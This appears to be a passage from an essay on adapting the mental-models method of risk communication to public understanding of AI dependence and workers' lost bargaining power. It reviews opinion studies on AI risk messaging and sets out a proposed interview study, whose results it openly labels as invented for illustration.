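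The human-sounding language made little or no difference. The results favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including views on losing control of AI and on AI replacing workers, and were inconclusive on the other. Repeated exposure over months could still have an effect. But for a single leaflet, the choice of which causes to explain probably matters more than whether to write "thinks" or "calculates".

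The 97 people who read about dangers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace people's work changed little, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so part of the drop in confidence could come from the questions. The question about society stayed the same, which makes that result more convincing.

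Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about his book, in which he argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated a discussion after the talk and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience and matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

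Eighty-nine people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 54 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

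The survey had no control group. Attendees had chosen to come, and may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares after listening to him. The survey recorded how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how confident they were, but not whether they could explain or criticise the argument. Their confidence also rose, which is an improvement only if their new estimates were better than the old ones.

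The AI studies measured quite different things:

| Study | Main outcomes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks Institute, survey experiments | Agreement with statements about AI, support for regulation | People who read no message |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about present and existential risks | People who read other headlines |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Other messages in the same set |
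| Hou and colleagues, human-sounding language | Views on responsibility, control, work, testing and society | People who read plainer wording |
| Hou and colleagues, articles about dangers | The same views | The same people before reading |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated chance of catastrophe, confidence, priority | The same people before the event |

Only FrameWorks comes close to measuring knowledge, and none of the studies tested whether people made choices that better served their own goals. The studies can help a campaigner choose a theme, but they offer little guidance on how to explain dependence or lost leverage.

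### How the choice of experts changes the result

Experts supply the correct answers for a knowledge test, and FrameWorks' work on defining AI shows how much this can matter. In a pilot survey, its staff asked 250 people about AI before and after giving each of them one of five definitions. One definition described AI as something that finds patterns in large amounts of data but lacks human awareness or consciousness. It was among the most effective at reducing the belief that AI is sentient, but the pilot had no control group because everyone read a definition.

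This is the kind of definition that seemed to reassure people who feared an AI takeover, which the FrameWorks Institute counts as progress. The evidence comes only from focus groups and interviews, where people began to describe AI as a technology that humans can control. The survey experiments included no questions about a takeover.

A specialist who thinks loss of control is likely would mark the same readers down. This specialist would say that the readers began with a reasonable fear, perhaps for a poor reason, and that the definition removed both and left them with a new misconception, that AI can't escape human control because it isn't conscious.

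The institute does warn that the definition might create a different misconception, that AI is objective and free of error, and recommends adding an explanation of biased data. Its experts on bias in public services were well placed to notice this problem. A panel that included specialists in loss of control would probably have asked for a second addition, and might have objected that "finding patterns" is a poor description of AI agents that carry out tasks on their own.

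The Harvard event is the reverse case. Soares would presumably say that the audience had moved closer to the truth, while FrameWorks would probably say that some of them had picked up a misconception. A survey of AI researchers could serve as a third standard. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for a similar question that did not ask them to assume companies would go unimpeded. By that standard, the audience's estimates were far too high at the start and then moved further away. But AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and a median hides the disagreement among specialists, so it would be unwise to treat 5 per cent as the correct answer.

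If researchers count a belief as a misconception only when it conflicts with something observed, they would not mark either the reassured readers or the alarmed audience wrong about the future. They could still test the reasoning, for example by asking whether it is true or false that people can always control a system as long as it isn't conscious. Someone who answers "true" has drawn a conclusion that the definition does not support, however likely she thinks a takeover is.

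## A study design for dependence and lost leverage

Nobody has carried out the study proposed below. A team would interview 25 office workers about AI and compare their answers with the diagram of the dependence and leverage chains. The results are invented to show how a team might interpret real ones.

The hardest choice, which comes before any interview, is which decision to study. The mental models approach starts from a decision, and individuals have few decisions to make about slow social change. Unlike a householder who can test for radon, a payroll clerk has no way to test whether her government will still need her in 20 years.

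### Choosing a decision

The decision determines what the experts have to cover. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin point out that in climate communication, a message about cutting emissions needs a different review of the science from one about preparing for floods. They also consider messages that target a specific action easier to write and follow. "What should people do about AI?" is therefore too broad. Narrower questions include how much of their work people should give to AI, whether their workplaces should keep staff who can take over from it, and which policies they should support.

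Delegating one's own work to AI is the case most like testing for radon, because a person can often change her habits without anyone's permission and can learn something about her own skills by working without AI for a day. Researchers could also start from the data in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) on which tasks workers want automated and where workers and AI experts disagree about how much human agency a job needs.

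But this decision has little to do with leverage. Sharma and colleagues note that deferring to an AI system is not a problem in itself, so a clerk could be right every time she delegates a task and still work for a firm that needs fewer clerks each year. Better personal habits would also not prevent teams of humans and AI from outcompeting people working alone, which Sharma and colleagues say could happen even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

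The workplace decision is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a council uses AI for its payroll, and keeping two clerks practised at doing the work themselves costs $6,000 a year. If the AI service failed or tripled its price, the council would lose $20,000 with practised clerks and $100,000 without them. Practice is worth the money if the yearly chance of either event is above 7.5 per cent (6,000 ÷ 80,000). A manager who thinks anyone could relearn payroll in a few days might put the loss without practice at only $30,000. He would pay for practice only if the chance were above 60 per cent (6,000 ÷ 10,000). His belief about relearning is decision-relevant, like the belief that radon contaminates a house permanently.

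This decision involves the whole dependence chain but only the start of the leverage chain, because a council with two well-practised clerks may not need the other ten. Most employees also can't make the decision themselves, though they can raise it with a manager or a union.

Support for a policy also counts as a decision. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom open their guide with citizens deciding whether to accept policies on climate change, vaccination and nanotechnology. *Developing communications about CCS* (Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan, 2015) describes another example, a project on carbon capture and storage (CCS), which puts carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants underground. The team wanted to help people decide whether Pennsylvania should include CCS in its electricity supply, rather than whether to build it at a particular site. People wanted to compare it with alternatives such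 as wind and solar, so the team wrote matching fact sheets on ten technologies. In *Informed public preferences for electricity portfolios with CCS and other low-carbon technologies* (Fleishman, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan, 2010), 60 people from Pittsburgh community groups read balanced materials and ranked the ten technologies and seven realistic combinations of them. They reluctantly accepted CCS as part of a larger mix.

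A study of AI could offer a similar set of policies, such as a rule that public offices keep staff who can take over from AI, a right to have a human decide one's case, free retraining, a basic income and a tax on AI use. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends the tax. It argues that governments funded by AI rather than by workers would lose their reason to look after citizens, so they should pass the tax before that happens. But a government that relied on this tax would be funded by AI, much as an oil state is funded by oil. Two people could therefore accept the whole leverage chain and disagree about the tax, so an interviewer has to ask which policies they prefer and how they think each would work.

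The policy decision seems best for this study because it is the only one of the three that involves the whole leverage chain. The workplace decision would suit a study of dependence alone, but the interviews can still start with it because it is familiar. People's choice of policy depends on their values as well as their beliefs. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin think persuasion may be justified only when an action would benefit everyone, so the eventual message should explain the links in the chain and leave the choice to the reader.

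### Whether the approach can scale

Researchers can interview very few of the millions of people who can support or oppose a policy. *The Limits of Science Communication?*, a 2023 reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff in *Issues in Science and Technology*, accepts that the approach is likely to work when scientists can engage directly with their audience. But it objects that such direct engagement is unusual, and that the process does not scale to the general public or to global risks such as climate change and biodiversity loss.

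The objection is weaker against the research than against the messaging that follows it. Researchers use interviews to decide what a message should contain, and the message can go to people who have never met a scientist. For example, a team can interview 25 people, survey 1,000 and print a million leaflets. Researchers have also been interviewing people about climate change, one of the reply's examples, since the early 1990s.

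Chatbots now make it possible to interview many more people. For *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 1,058 American adults in August 2025 about AI's economic effects. It asked open questions for up to 30 minutes and had instructions not to suggest answers. Participants received $16 each, about $17,000 in total, which is a small sum for so many interviews. The researchers then used a language model to sort the answers into themes. These included 16 of the 22 themes they had found in six published reports on AI and the economy.

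The missing themes included mental health at work and the fairness of AI in hiring, which the chatbot had not asked about. The chatbot could miss lost leverage in the same way. The analysis also produced topics, such as job losses and inequality, but not the links between them, which a mental models study needs. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research, so they may be unusually comfortable with technology.

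Liu and colleagues also analysed Reddit posts. The government's role accounted for 1.3 per cent of the quotations from Reddit and 26 per cent of those from the interviews, where it was one of three planned subjects. People may seldom think of government when they discuss AI and money, but have plenty to say about it when asked. The proposed study should therefore record whether the participant or the interviewer brought up government first.

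The objection is stronger for delivering the message. The 60 people in Pittsburgh had agreed to read the materials, but most people who receive a leaflet have not. Many will also have heard one side already. In related experiments, people who first saw a one-sided appeal for or against carbon capture interpreted balanced information in light of that appeal. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues therefore recommend informing people early. It is probably too late for AI and jobs, but perhaps not for the leverage argument, which fewer people seem to have heard.

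A citizen also has less reason than a householder to study a leaflet, because her one vote will probably not decide the policy. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, adapt the approach to public decisions about emerging technologies, but no adaptation can make one vote more likely to decide the policy. The approach can probably improve what the public is told about a systemic risk, but there is much less evidence that it can get a large public to listen.

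### The interview prompts

The team would recruit people from offices that already use AI, such as councils, insurers and hospitals, and include both new staff and people close to retirement. The interviewer would use these prompts in order:

1. "Tell me what you think happens when a workplace starts using AI."
2. "You mentioned [the person's own words]. What would that lead to?"
3. "Think of something AI does where you work. How would people manage if it stopped tomorrow?"
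4. "What happens to people's knowledge of a job when they stop doing it?"
5. "When staff want something changed, what makes managers listen or not listen?"
6. "What makes a government pay attention to ordinary people?"
7. "Would AI make any difference to what you've just told me?"
8. "What, if anything, should the government do about AI at work, and what would that change?"

The prompts don't mention disempowerment, dependence or leverage, because these words would reveal what the researchers are looking for and could put people off. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin describe conservative American towns that prepared for extreme weather without using the term "climate change". Similarly, people who have nothing to say about "disempowerment" might have a lot to say about why managers listen to them.

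The interviewer repeats the second prompt until the person has nothing to add, so that the interview doesn't stop at "it'll take our jobs". The questions about managers and governments don't mention AI, because someone may know that strikes matter without having applied this to automation. The seventh prompt then brings AI back without suggesting whether it would make any difference.

Coders count a link as unprompted if the participant gives it in reply to either of the first two prompts, and as prompted if she gives it later. After the last prompt, she ranks cards that name the five policies. She doesn't see fact sheets about the policies yet, because the sheets would explain the links the researchers want to hear about.

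### Coding 25 invented interviews

The table shows invented results for the eight links. People in the "rejected it" column considered a link and said that it was wrong.

| Link in the expert diagram | Unprompted | Only when prompted | Rejected it | Didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI → more delegation | 17 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| More delegation → lost skills | 14 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Lost skills → higher cost of reversal | 4 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
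| Higher cost of reversal → more delegation | 2 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| More delegation → less need for human labour | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Less need for labour → weaker bargaining power | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Weaker bargaining power → less responsive institutions | 0 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Less responsive institutions → more delegation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

The most important missing link is that weaker bargaining power could make institutions less responsive. Fifteen of the 25 people said unprompted that employers would need less human labour, but nobody added that institutions might then become less responsive. If these 25 people were a random sample, as many as 11 per cent of the population might still volunteer the idea. Four people made the connection when prompted, so it may not be hard to explain.

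More people left out the last link in the table, but that link is mostly conjecture, and knowing about it would probably not change which policy someone preferred. A message could reasonably omit it too.

Nine people denied that losing skills makes it harder to stop relying on AI, and said their office could go back to doing the work by hand straight away. That effect has been argued for but not observed, so the coder can't yet call their answer a misconception. But the team could test what they said about their offices by giving staff a copy of last month's records and asking them to redo by hand one task that AI now does. If six of the nine work in offices that fail this test, those six have a misconception about their own office. The other three may be right about theirs, and the test wouldn't show that any of the nine is wrong about offices in general.

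Seven people said that AI would not reduce the need for human labour because new kinds of work would appear. The coder must record this as a disagreement, since specialists dispute the point too. Scoring it as an error would classify 28 per cent of the sample as misinformed for making a disputed forecast. The same rule applies to the six who said that elections would keep governments responsive.

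Suppose also that 11 people described something missing from the diagram. In their experience, workers who hand over a task can remember the steps for a long time but soon stop noticing when a result looks wrong. One payroll clerk says she could still run the payroll by hand but would no longer spot an overtime claim that was too high. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might stop investing in skills, but not the order in which those skills fade.

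The coder would give this idea a new code. Interviewees in the carbon capture study similarly asked how long each technology would last, which the experts had included in its cost without saying so. The AI team could split "lost skills" into the ability to do the work and the ability to notice mistakes, then recruit a psychologist who studies skill loss to check whether the workers are right. If they are, an annual practice day might preserve the ability to do the work but not the ability to notice mistakes, and anyone writing a rule that offices must keep staff "able to take over" would have to specify which ability they meant.

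### Deciding in advance what counts as a gap

Boase and colleagues warn that researchers may wrongly assume the expert and public models differ enough to justify a message. Before the first interview, the team should therefore write down how it will interpret the results, because otherwise almost any difference could look like a gap.

Some differences are only in the words people use. An office worker who says the software company would "have us over a barrel", for example, has described a high cost of reversal. For *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), researchers in New Zealand asked 31 people to map where uncertainty in hazard science comes from. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped them and drew connections. Lay people focused more on control and safety, while scientists focused on formal models of risk and likelihood.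 People with more scientific training made more organised maps. A coder who looked for experts' terms or neatly connected ideas could therefore miss what a lay person knows.

A what-if question can show whether someone uses a link, whatever she calls it. The interviewer could ask whether the software company could charge as much if the office kept two people in practice. For a disputed link, the interviewer should ask the person to assume the disputed part, as in "Suppose the country needed far fewer workers. Would anything change between people and the government?" She can answer this without believing it will happen. What-if questions give strong hints, so they come after the eight prompts.

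| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Most people don't give the link in any words or use it to answer a what-if question | A real gap |
| Most people use the link but describe it differently | Different words |
| People use the link but reject it as a forecast, and give a reason | A disagreement about causes |
| People accept the same links and expect the same effects from each policy, but prefer different policies | Different values |

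A woman who looks after her mother might accept every link in the leverage chain and still want cheap AI care as soon as possible. Explaining the chain to her again wouldn't change her mind, because she already understands it and has different priorities.

In the invented results, the link from less need for labour to weaker bargaining power is probably not a real gap in people's understanding. Twelve people gave it once the interviewer asked why managers listen, so they seem to know it but not to connect it with AI. The link to less responsive institutions is more likely to be a gap, provided the 15 people who left it out also fail to use it when answering the what-if question. A survey would then have to show that the gap is common.

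The message should address a real gap only if filling it could change a choice. To test this, the team could randomly assign half of a new sample to read an explanation of the link between dependence and lost leverage and half to read about something unrelated, then ask everyone to rank the policies. If the two groups' rankings differ and those who read the explanation give the link as their reason, the gap is decision-relevant. If they can explain the link but rank the policies about the same as the other group, they may consider it weak or care more about something else, and the message could leave it out.

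### Keeping the expert model up to date

An expert model of AI could go out of date before the team has finished coding its data, while a model of radon can last for decades. The method can still be useful while the science is unsettled. According to *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, health authorities had to inform the public about COVID-19 without scientific consensus, and understanding people's mental models can help in such conditions. Messages written under these conditions should state when they were written, since the science may change.

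Each link in the AI model should have a date, a status, the names of the experts who accept it, and a finding that would change its status. For example, the link showing that lost skills make it harder to take work back from AI might go from "argued" to "observed" once enough offices had tried to do so. The same experts could recheck the disputed links every six months, and again just before the survey and before the message is printed.

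Asking language models to update the diagram would be quicker, but it could make specialists look more united than they are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent for the models and from 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. The models also named loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88 per cent of their answers, so a diagram they drafted might well have no leverage chain.

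The team should also repeat the interviews, perhaps every year. In *Eliciting mental models of science and risk for disaster communication*, Doyle and colleagues (2022) recommend more research on how mental models change with time, experience and public education. Most of the interviewees should be new each time, because an interview can change how someone thinks about the subject.

If both the public and the expert model have changed, comparing each year's interviews with that year's model can be misleading. In the invented table of results, people gave an average of four of the eight links, with or without a prompt. Suppose those interviews took place in 2027, and that by 2028 the experts have added four links. The team can score both sets of interviews against both models:

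| | 2027 model, 8 links | 2028 model, 12 links |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 interviews | 4.0 links (50%) | 5.0 links (42%) |
| 2028 interviews | 4.4 links (55%) | 5.4 links (45%) |

People gave more links in 2028 than in 2027, whichever model the team uses. The public's score seems to fall from 50 to 45 per cent only because each year's answers are scored against that year's model, and the 2028 model has more links. The 42 per cent is probably a little too low, because nobody in 2027 asked about the four new links. The team can reduce this problem by keeping the first two prompts the same every year and comparing only the replies to those.
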